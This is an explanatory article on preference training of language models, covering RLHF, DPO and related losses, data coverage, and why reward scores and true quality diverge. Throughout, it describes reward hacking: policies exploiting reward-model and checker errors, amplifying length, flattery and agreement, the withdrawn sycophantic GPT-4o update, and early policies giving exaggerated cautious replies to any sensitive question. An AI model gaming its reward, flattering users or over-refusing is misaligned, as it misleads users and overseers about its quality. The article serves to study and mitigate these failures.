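# Plateaus and reward over-optimisation in preference training, and when exploration helps

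## How preference training works, with fixed pairs and with fresh ones

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, after the model has learned to predict text and then to imitate good answers. It uses comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a typical example from a public dataset. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second answer. Developers like comparisons because most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

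Developers use comparisons between answers in two main ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model, which scores answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. With either method, developers can use a fixed set of comparisons or keep adding new ones as the model changes, and that choice affects how far training can go before it stalls or does harm.

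The policy, π, is the language model treated as a probability distribution over answers, where π(y) is the probability that it gives answer y to a certain prompt. The reference policy, π_ref, is the same model at the start of preference training. The formulas below concern one prompt at a time, so they omit it from the notation.

### From comparisons to a reward

Nearly all of this work rests on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden reward r, and the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference:

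P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward answer has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88 per cent chance. Adding ten points to every answer's reward leaves these chances unchanged, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, not its absolute level.

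Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a pretrained language model's output layer with one that returns a single number, r. Training then minimises −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) over the dataset, where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Liu and colleagues point out that if the network's internal features stay fixed, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features.

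The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent every set of preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B 75 per cent of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1, and prefer B to C by the same margin. The model then requires odds of 9 to 1 for A over C, or 90 per cent. If people choose A over C only 75 per cent of the time, no set of rewards fits, even though everyone would rank the three answers in the same order. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that rewards can represent a set of preferences if and only if the log-odds sum to zero round every triangle of answers. When they do not, using a bigger network does not remove the misfit.

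### The penalty for drifting, and the best policy

A learned reward is only an estimate, so RLHF does not maximise it outright. The standard objective is

average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where both averages run over answers drawn from the policy. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. (Several papers write τ for β.) Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give two reasons for the penalty: it holds the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

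This objective has an exact solution. Define

π_best(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Putting this into the objective and collecting terms turns it into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_best).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and equals zero only when π and π_best are the same, so π_best is the optimum. It is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward.

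Suppose a prompt asks why the sky is blue. The reference model gives a short correct answer, A, with probability 0.10 and a rambling one, B, with probability 0.20. All other answers share the remaining 0.70. If A's reward is 0.2 higher than that of every other answer, the best policy with β = 1 raises A's probability only from 0.10 to 0.12. With β = 0.1, the exponent is ten times larger, and A's probability rises to 0.45.

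### From the best policy to the DPO loss

Computing Z would mean summing over every possible text, which is hopeless. DPO gets round this by running the formula backwards. Solve it for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π_best(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and β log Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a prediction about human preference that contains nothing except the policy and the reference. Rafailov and colleagues therefore train the policy as if it were a reward model. Its implicit reward for an answer is β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). Write h for the gap between the two log ratios,

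h = log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)),

and the DPO loss on one comparison is −log σ(βh).

In the blue sky example, suppose β = 0.1 and the rater preferred A. Before training, the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero, the predicted preference for A is 50 per cent and the loss is 0.693. After some training steps, the policy gives A a probability of 0.15 and B a probability of 0.10.

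| | Answer A (preferred) | Answer B (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Policy probability | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Ratio of policy to reference | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Implicit reward | +0.041 | −0.069 |

The implicit rewards differ by 0.110. The predicted chance that A wins is σ(0.110), or 52.7 per cent, and the loss is 0.640. Each further step on this pair raises log π(A) and lowers log π(B). The step's weight is β times the predicted chance that B wins, which is 47.3 per cent here. Pairs that the implicit reward already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore hardly change the model.

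Because β is small, those numbers look modest for a policy that has tripled A's odds against B. If 80 per cent of raters preferred A, the loss would be lowest when those odds had grown by a factor of 4^(1/β), which is 4 at β = 1 and about a million at β = 0.1.

The loss can also stay the same when both answers become less likely. Suppose the policy had instead moved to 0.05 for A and 0.033 for B. The ratios would be one half and one sixth, so h and the loss would be the same as before, but the probability lost by A and B would have gone to answers that nobody compared. Wills and colleagues make the general point that DPO rewards a shift in the relative odds of two answers, which does not by itself establish that the model now writes better ones.

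### Two other losses on the same gap

If every rater prefers A, the Bradley–Terry model can match that certainty only with an infinite reward gap, so DPO keeps widening h for as long as training lasts, whatever β is. Such unanimous preferences are common in small datasets because most pairs have only one label. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, add that a separate reward model tends to underfit these labels, which limits the gap, and that DPO loses this limit because it has no separate reward model.

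Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives h a finite target of 1/(2β) and penalises the squared distance from it. In their example, two answers are equally likely under the reference and one always wins. DPO drives the winner's probability to 1 for every β, while IPO stops at σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.993 for β = 0.1, so β still limits how far the policy moves from the reference.

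SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses a hinge loss, which falls linearly as the preferred answer's lead grows and stays at zero once the lead reaches a set margin. The version for human feedback, *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), applied the hinge to the plain log probabilities of the two answers and added a term that rewards the model for reproducing a good target text. A later variant divides each answer's probability by its probability under the reference model, as DPO does. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents this variant alongside the other two losses.

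| Loss | Formula | Value in the example (h = 1.10, β = 0.1) | Where the push on a pair ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βh) | 0.64 | Nowhere; it fades as h grows |
| IPO | (h − 1/(2β))² | 15.2 | At h = 5; beyond that it reverses |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βh) | 0.89 | At h = 10 |

The sizes of the three losses are not comparable, so the last column is the one that matters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) treat all three as one family, in which the loss is a convex function of βh. They write IPO as (βh − 1)², which puts the target for h at 1/β, so comparisons of β across papers have to allow for a factor of two.

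### Offline, iterative and online loops

None of these losses specifies where the answers come from. The original DPO recipe draws pairs of answers from the reference policy, has people label them, and then trains only on that dataset, which is called offline training. A developer can also stop partway, draw new pairs from the improved policy, and continue with the same loss.

| | Offline | Iterative | Online |
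|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the answers | The reference policy or other models, before training | The policy as it stood at the start of the round | The current policy |
| New labels | None | Between rounds | Throughout training |
| Updates between refreshes | All of them | Many, often a full pass through the data | One, or a few |

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treat the columns as values of a single parameter, s. One copy of the model learns and another writes the answers, and s is the number of updates the learner makes before the writer receives its new weights. Offline training is s = ∞ and fully online training is s = 1; they also ran 5, 10 and 100. A larger s lets many machines generate the answers for a whole interval of s updates in parallel, without waiting for the learner.

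Off-policy and on-policy are sometimes confused with offline and online. Offline and online usually indicate whether the dataset stays fixed. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses off-policy and on-policy to describe whether the answers come from another source or from the model being trained. A fixed dataset that the reference policy wrote is on-policy at the first update and becomes less so with each later update. A public dataset of other models' answers is off-policy from the start.

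The SLiC-HF experiments suggest why it matters which model wrote the summaries, though they date from 2023 and used small summarisation models. Training directly on 64,000 human comparisons of summaries by several other models lowered the loss as expected, but the trained model's summaries kept getting longer without levelling off. Training converged when the researchers instead drew eight summaries per document from their own starting model and had a trained ranking model order them. They suspected that using other models' summaries had caused the problem. Both experiments were offline, because even the second drew its summaries only from the starting model and not from the model as it improved.

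Fresh pairs can also change which policy a loss favours. Calandriello and colleagues show that offline IPO favours a policy whose answers beat those of the fixed source, while online IPO favours a game-theoretic equilibrium of the policy playing against itself. For DPO, if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the RLHF optimum is a stationary point of both the offline and online versions. Any advantage of online DPO in that setting must then come from how well the data allow training to find that optimum.

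The KL divergence that the objective penalises is an average over the policy's own answers, so measuring it requires sampling some. RLHF does this at every step, but offline DPO never does. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that when the dataset leaves gaps, a DPO policy's KL divergence from the reference can be infinite, even though DPO's loss is derived from an objective that penalises that divergence.

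### Who labels the new pairs

Fresh answers need new labels, which commonly come from one of three sources. The most direct is to ask people again. They can judge whatever the policy now writes, including kinds of answer that did not exist when the project began, but asking them is slow and expensive. In practice, this suits iterative rounds better than a loop that needs labels every few seconds.

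Most online experiments use a fixed reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues score several answers to each prompt with an openly available one, Athene-RM-8B, and pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. This is inexpensive and can keep pace with training. However, a fixed model gets no new information about human preferences, and it was trained on older answers. Reward models also make considerable errors. In the SLiC-HF work, the trained reward model agreed with human raters on 71 per cent of held-out comparisons, and a ranking model that took both summaries as input together agreed on 73 per cent. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human labels, and the rest is model error that further training can exploit.

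The last option is a fixed AI judge, a general language model instructed to pick the better of two answers. It doesn't need its own set of comparisons to train on and may handle unfamiliar text better than a reward model, but its criteria are just as fixed. Every new label from it is evidence if the goal is to produce answers that the judge picks, but if the goal is to produce answers that people prefer, a label is evidence only to the extent that the judge agrees with people.

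Standard RLHF therefore uses fresh answers, generated during training, but relies on human judgements collected beforehand. The term "online" doesn't specify which of these is fresh, so when an experiment shows a gain from online training, it is important to know whether the answers or the human judgements were fresh.

### Coverage

How much a model can learn from a set of comparisons depends on whether the set includes the answers that the best policy would give. This is called coverage. Song and colleagues define it using the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy of interest to its probability under the distribution that supplied the training answers. The coverage coefficient is the largest such ratio over all prompts and answers, so a small coefficient means good coverage.

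Suppose the reference gives an excellent answer with probability 0.001 and the best policy would give it with probability 0.5, a ratio of 500. On average, it takes about 1,000 samples from the reference, or 500 comparisons, to see the answer once, and there is a 37 per cent chance that it won't appear in the first 1,000 samples. It would take about 20 samples from a policy that already gives the answer one time in twenty.

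An answer only has to be moderately better than the others to produce such a ratio. By the formula for the best policy, with β = 0.1 and all other answers equal in reward, a reward advantage of 0.69 is enough to raise an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.5. Under Bradley–Terry, people prefer an answer with that advantage two times out of three. The KL divergence is a poor warning of such a ratio because it takes the ratio's logarithm, so it is only about 2.8 units between the best policy and the reference.

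Song and colleagues use coverage to distinguish the two families of method. They prove that DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the training distribution covers every possible policy. RLHF needs coverage only of policies within a certain KL distance of the reference, because it can measure that distance and keep the policy within the limit. The proofs assume Bradley–Terry preferences and bounded rewards. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), a later analysis, gives an error that shrinks in proportion to √(C/n) for a method that always samples from the reference, where C is a coverage coefficient and n is the number of comparisons. At that rate, if coverage is worse and C is a hundred times larger, the method needs a hundred times as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy.

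### Plateau and over-optimisation

Training can fall short in two ways that researchers often conflate. Telling them apart requires a measure of true quality, called the gold reward, which comes from human votes or from a larger model that stands in for them. The proxy is the score that training pushes up, either the reward model's score or the implicit reward.

On a plateau, more training or more data of the same kind does not raise the gold reward. In over-optimisation, the gold reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. DPO has no separate proxy, so for DPO the term means that further drift from the reference model lowers true quality. Suppose a model wins 50, 58 and then 60 per cent of comparisons against a fixed opponent at successive checkpoints. If the next two checkpoints also give 60, it is on a plateau; if they give 57 and 52, it is over-optimising. The proxy may rise smoothly in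 both cases, so the training curve alone cannot distinguish them.

Plateaus and over-optimisation need different remedies. A model on a plateau may have nothing left to learn from its pairs, in which case it needs different ones. A model that is over-optimising has been trained too far on a faulty signal. Stopping earlier would have prevented the decline in quality, whereas on a plateau it only saves computing time. With DPO on a fixed dataset, performance can level off and then decline.

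## Why the reward score and true quality part as training goes on

Over-optimisation is easier to see with a separate reward model than with DPO, because researchers can plot the proxy and gold rewards side by side. Measuring true quality with people, however, means paying raters to compare many checkpoints of the same run. Before 2022, researchers often noticed the gap between the reward score and true quality but seldom measured it carefully.

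### A second reward model as a check

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their human comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained the policy against one reward model and used the other only to score the results, much as a held-out test set is used to detect overfitting. Across models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the two scores always agreed early in training and later diverged, with the test model's score lower. Larger reward models were more robust.

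This check catches only some errors. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists three sources of error that John Schulman distinguished in a 2023 talk: the reward model may be unable to fit human preferences, it may overfit its sample of comparisons, and the policy may be trained too hard against it. A second reward model fitted to different comparisons will not share the quirks of the first sample, but it may well share a bias that comes from the raters or the type of model, and then both scores rise together. A gap between the scores is therefore good evidence of over-optimisation, while agreement is only weak evidence against it.

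Bai and colleagues also noticed that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Their explanation was that, for small changes to the policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, while the reward grows in proportion to the change. Doubling the reward gain therefore takes about four times the KL. For this reason, later work usually plots results against d = √KL.

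### Replacing the raters with a model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human raters by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. Its scores served as the gold reward. The researchers used the GPT-3 models and prompts behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher score as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against the proxy alone.

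They used the proxy in two ways. In reinforcement learning, they updated the policy's weights with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. In best-of-n sampling, they left the weights fixed, sampled n answers from the policy and kept the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, which is 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

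With both methods, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. This smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts, and single prompts are erratic. For example, one prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten samples, the answer with the highest score from a small proxy was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Out of 100 samples, it was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, and the gold score was back up to 0.55.

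### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues set the average gold reward of the initial policy to zero and scaled the gold scores to unit variance. The averages then followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

In both formulas, a describes the early gain and b describes the loss that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The researchers fitted a and b separately for each method.

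For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where it is a²/(4b). The gain falls back to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and therefore four times the KL.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, which reaches zero at d = e^(a/b − 1). The reward peaks there, at a value of b·d. The gain falls back to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is e times the distance to the peak, or about 7.4 times the KL at the peak.

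As an illustration, a could be 1 for both methods, with b at 0.25 for best-of-n and 0.4 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 (peak, n ≈ 147) | 1.45 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 1.68 |
| 16 | 0 (n ≈ 24 million) | 1.78 |
| 20 | – | 1.79 (peak) |
| 50 | – | 1.54 |
| 100 | – | 0.79 |
| 148 | – | 0 |

The reinforcement learning curve is flat around its peak, so stopping at a KL of 16 instead of 20 loses almost no true quality. But the position of the peak is very sensitive to b, because b appears in an exponent. Lowering b from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from a KL of 20 to 41 and raises its height from 1.79 to 2.24.

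The best-of-n formula is better supported than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

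Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than the other method for the same gain, since each update starts from the policy the last one produced. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods optimise. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward.

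Later work has found the same pattern without an artificial gold reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) measured best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. With several reward models, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew.

### What moves the peak

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, b fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same value of a for all sizes. By the formulas above, a smaller b means that true quality peaks later and higher.

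More comparisons also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times brought no improvement, whereas using 8,000 different ones helped substantially. Beyond that, a and b did not follow a clear pattern as the dataset grew.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to that question with newer and larger models. Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N such draws is about σ√(2 log N) above the average when N is large. A policy with a KL budget of K can do roughly as well as if it chose the best of e^K answers, and M comparisons can give information about no more than 2M answers. The possible gain is therefore limited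 to about

σ · √(2 · min(K, log M)).

Once K exceeds log M, further drift cannot raise this ceiling but does expose the policy to more of the proxy's errors. Developers should therefore let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold reward grew in line with √log M, which explained 99 per cent of the variation for the smallest proxy. A straight line in log M fitted that proxy's results almost as well, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth. Increasing M 500-fold, as they did, raises √log M by only 40 per cent. They optimised by selecting or reweighting samples from a fixed policy, and left tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work.

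Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation when Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was nearly the same. Two sizes are limited evidence, however. Gao and colleagues also warned that these models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and that the trends might not hold for models that can.

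They left the KL penalty out of most runs. More surprisingly, when they varied it, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller distance, which affected gold reward in the same way as stopping earlier. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise gold reward. They cautioned that this might depend on their training settings.

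*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with an ordinary proxy reward, the policy trained with a KL penalty performed much better than the one trained without, which ended up far from the reference and performed poorly. This result is compatible with the finding above if the unpenalised run continued past its peak. A penalty or a well-timed stop can prevent that, but the developer needs some measure of true quality to choose β or the stopping point.

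### Why optimisation finds the errors

Some disappointment is unavoidable even if the reward model's errors are pure chance. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold gain is then a fixed share of the proxy gain:

variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of noise).

If the proxy's error has the same variance as true quality, an answer that scores 3 points above average on the proxy is on average only 1.5 points better, because selecting for high scores partly selects for errors that raise the score. The gold reward still rises with the proxy, so this kind of noise makes progress slower than it looks but never reverses it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the rise and fall of the gold reward inevitable for a broad class of methods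 that includes best-of-n, but that cannot hold for every kind of reward error, since this kind causes no fall.

The gold reward can fall only if the proxy overrates some answers enough to rank them above better ones. An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has three answers. The reference policy gives a good one (quality 0.9) and a fair one (0.6) 49 per cent of the time each, and a bad one (0.4) 2 per cent of the time. The proxy score is 0.6 times the quality, plus a bonus of 0.4 that only the bad answer gets, for some irrelevant feature. The scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. As β is lowered, the best policy for this proxy changes as follows, by the formula in the previous section.

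| β | Probability of the bad answer | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, the model mostly shifts from the fair answer to the good one, and quality improves. Once the fair answer has almost disappeared, the proxy can rise further only if the bad answer replaces the good one.

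Testing the reward model on typical answers is unlikely to reveal such an error. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a reward model that is right about one common good answer and wrong about a rare group of bad ones. Suppose the bad answers make up 1 per cent of the reference policy's output, and the reward model scores them one point above the good answer when they should be one point below it. The model's mean squared error is only 0.04, and a random sample of 69 answers has an even chance of containing no bad ones. Yet with β = 0.1, the policy that maximises the penalised objective gives a bad answer more than 99 per cent of the time.

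Reward models also tend to be least accurate on rare answers, because they learn from comparisons between ordinary answers and have to extrapolate to score anything else. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) identifies this extrapolation error as one of the main causes of over-optimisation, and adds that unfamiliar answers tend to become more frequent as the policy trains. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to this error, so they interpret b as a measure of how robust the reward model is.

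The extrapolation often follows a spurious feature, one that accompanied good answers in the training data without making them good. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give excessive length, deferential phrasing and agreement with the user as examples in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They argue that these features are easier for a policy to produce than better reasoning, so optimisation amplifies them first.

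In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it three days later because it endorsed almost anything users told it. According to Lambert, who draws on OpenAI's own report, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the main rewards. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in comparison tests preferred the new version. Some expert testers said it felt off, but no test measured flattery before release. The episode shows that even fresh human judgements can be a faulty proxy for quality, though it was not a controlled experiment.

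### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

Errors in the proxy reward do more damage at the top of the scale than at the bottom. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case in which gold rewards under the reference policy are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy gives the same set of scores but may assign them to the wrong answers. The best policy for the proxy weights each answer by e^(u/β), where u is its proxy score. With β = 0.1, the top tenth of answers gets 63 per cent of the policy's probability and the bottom half gets less than 1 per cent, so mistakes in the bottom half hardly matter.

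Suppose the proxy ranks the lower half correctly but reverses the order of the upper half. Light optimisation improves the policy by moving it away from the lower half, but under heavy optimisation the policy concentrates on the answer with the highest proxy score, whose true quality is 0.5, no better than the reference policy's average. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a proxy that ranks the top 10 per cent correctly comes close to the best possible result at moderate KL, even if it misjudges the rest.

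They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, using rubrics as the reward. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for a prompt. One language model wrote the criteria and another checked each answer against them. The initial rubrics agreed with the gold judge, GPT-4.1, on 66 per cent of answer pairs from a weak model but only 40 per cent of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so 40 per cent does not mean worse than guessing. In long runs on medical and financial prompts, policies trained on these rubrics improved early and then declined rapidly in win rate and on professional benchmarks.

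Refining the rubrics to separate pairs of very good answers raised their agreement with the judge on those pairs to 49 per cent, and adding more varied answers delayed the decline until late in training. On medical prompts, the win rate against a stronger model rose from 22 per cent with the initial rubrics to 34 per cent with the refined and varied ones. The varied rubrics agreed with the judge slightly less often on pairs of very good answers than the less varied set, 48 per cent against 49, but still produced the better policy, so accuracy on such pairs cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the benchmark scores are the more independent evidence.

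Bai and colleagues saw signs of the same weakness in 2022. Their final reward model agreed with human raters on 74 per cent of comparisons between answers from their basic models, but on only 67 per cent when the answers came from policies already trained with RLHF. Part of that drop may be because the answers being compared were closer in quality, which makes them harder for people to judge too.

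They also describe how a dataset can lack good examples. To find their assistant's weak points, they had raters try to provoke harmful answers and pick the more harmful of two replies. The data therefore contained examples of what to avoid but few excellent replies to harmful requests. Early policies learned to give the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, for example by advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. These policies' harmlessness scores were at the top of the range found in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still well within it. A policy can thus be over-optimised on one kind of prompt and under-trained on another.

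### When a KL penalty cannot help

A KL penalty limits the damage only if the policy must move far from the reference model to reach large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that whether this holds depends on the tail of the reward distribution, meaning how quickly extreme scores become rare. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.) In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the chance of a score above t falls at least exponentially as t grows, while in a heavy-tailed distribution it falls more slowly than any exponential.

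Suppose a policy copies the reference policy almost all the time, but with probability 1/t it gives an answer whose proxy score is above t. This raises the average proxy score by about 1 or more, however large t is. The KL divergence from the reference depends on how rare such answers were under it.

| | Probability under the policy | KL cost if the tail falls as 1/t³ (heavy) | KL cost if the tail falls as e^(−t) (light) |
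|---|---|---|---|
| t = 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| t = 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence required shrinks towards zero as the scores become more extreme. The same construction can therefore make the average proxy reward arbitrarily large with almost no KL divergence. If the extreme scores are all error, true quality does not change. A larger β does not prevent this, because there is almost no divergence to penalise. With the light tail, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in proxy reward.

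Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without bound if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit. In tests of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, they found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable under the language model that producing it 1 per cent of the time would add over 13 units of KL, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

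Gao and colleagues, however, observed over-optimisation with similar kinds of reward model. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because the reward model's errors are not independent of quality. In one of their examples, the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly right but makes large errors, averaging zero, on ordinary ones. Almost all the highest proxy scores then go to ordinary answers whose errors raise their scores, so strong optimisation does not improve quality. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

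Heavy tails may matter more for other rewards, such as trading profit, which is known to be heavy-tailed. Capping the reward removes the loophole, but it would also leave a trading system with no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) compared the usual KL penalty with Rényi divergences in experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards. Under the KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then fell as the proxy increased. With Rényi divergences of higher order, which penalise large increases in an answer's probability more severely, gold and proxy rose together more consistently.

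Even without heavy tails, a KL limit may not prevent reward hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies training against automatic checkers, notes that the limit keeps hacking rare only if the limit is small and the reference policy rarely hacks. If the reference policy exploits a checker error once in 1,000 answers, a KL limit of 0.05 keeps the rate below about 2.3 per cent. A limit of 4, where the best-of-n example above reached its peak, allows a rate of up to 67 per cent.

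## Why DPO on a fixed dataset levels off and then declines

The quality of a DPO-trained model also tends to rise and then fall as the model moves away from the reference model, even though DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Offline DPO never samples from the policy, so training doesn't evaluate what the model would currently write.

### Why learning slows while drift continues

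The DPO update on a pair is proportional to β · σ(−βh), so it fades as the gap h between the two log ratios widens. With β = 0.1:

| Gap h | Predicted chance that the preferred answer wins | Weight σ(−βh) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.119 |
| 40 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| 80 | 99.97% | 0.0003 |

A gap of 40 can come from small changes in the probability of each token, because h adds up over all the tokens (words and pieces of words) in an answer. If both answers have 200 tokens, the gap reaches 40 when each token of the preferred answer has become about 10 per cent more likely and each token of the rejected one about 10 per cent less likely. The pair then influences the model less than 4 per cent as strongly as it did originally. Once most pairs in a fixed dataset have reached that stage, further passes teach the model little and its progress plateaus.

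When all the labels on a pair favour the same answer, the gap h keeps growing, but more and more slowly. If each step widens the gap in proportion to the weight, the gap takes about fifty times as many steps to grow from 40 to 80 as from 0 to 40. Fading updates therefore explain the plateau better than they explain the decline. But with a small β, the policy can drift a long way before the updates fade. At β = 0.01, the weight falls to 0.018 only when the gap reaches 400.

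The fading also gives mislabelled pairs more influence. Suppose raters marked the wrong answer in 2 per cent of pairs, and the policy has learned to favour the truly better answer by a gap of 40 in every pair. The mislabelled pairs then have h = −40 and a weight of 0.982, about 55 times that of the others, and supply just over half of the total weight. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that fitting even one wrong label can drive the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's towards infinity.

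Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, works out how far the gap gets in practice. Kruzhilov assumes that training on a pair effectively ends when β · σ(−βh) drops below some tolerance τ, which stands for noise, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. The final gap is then

h = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1).

If β is below 2τ, the updates are too weak from the start and the policy hardly moves. The gap is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ and shrinks as β rises further, so the usual rule that a smaller β allows more drift holds only above about 4.6τ.

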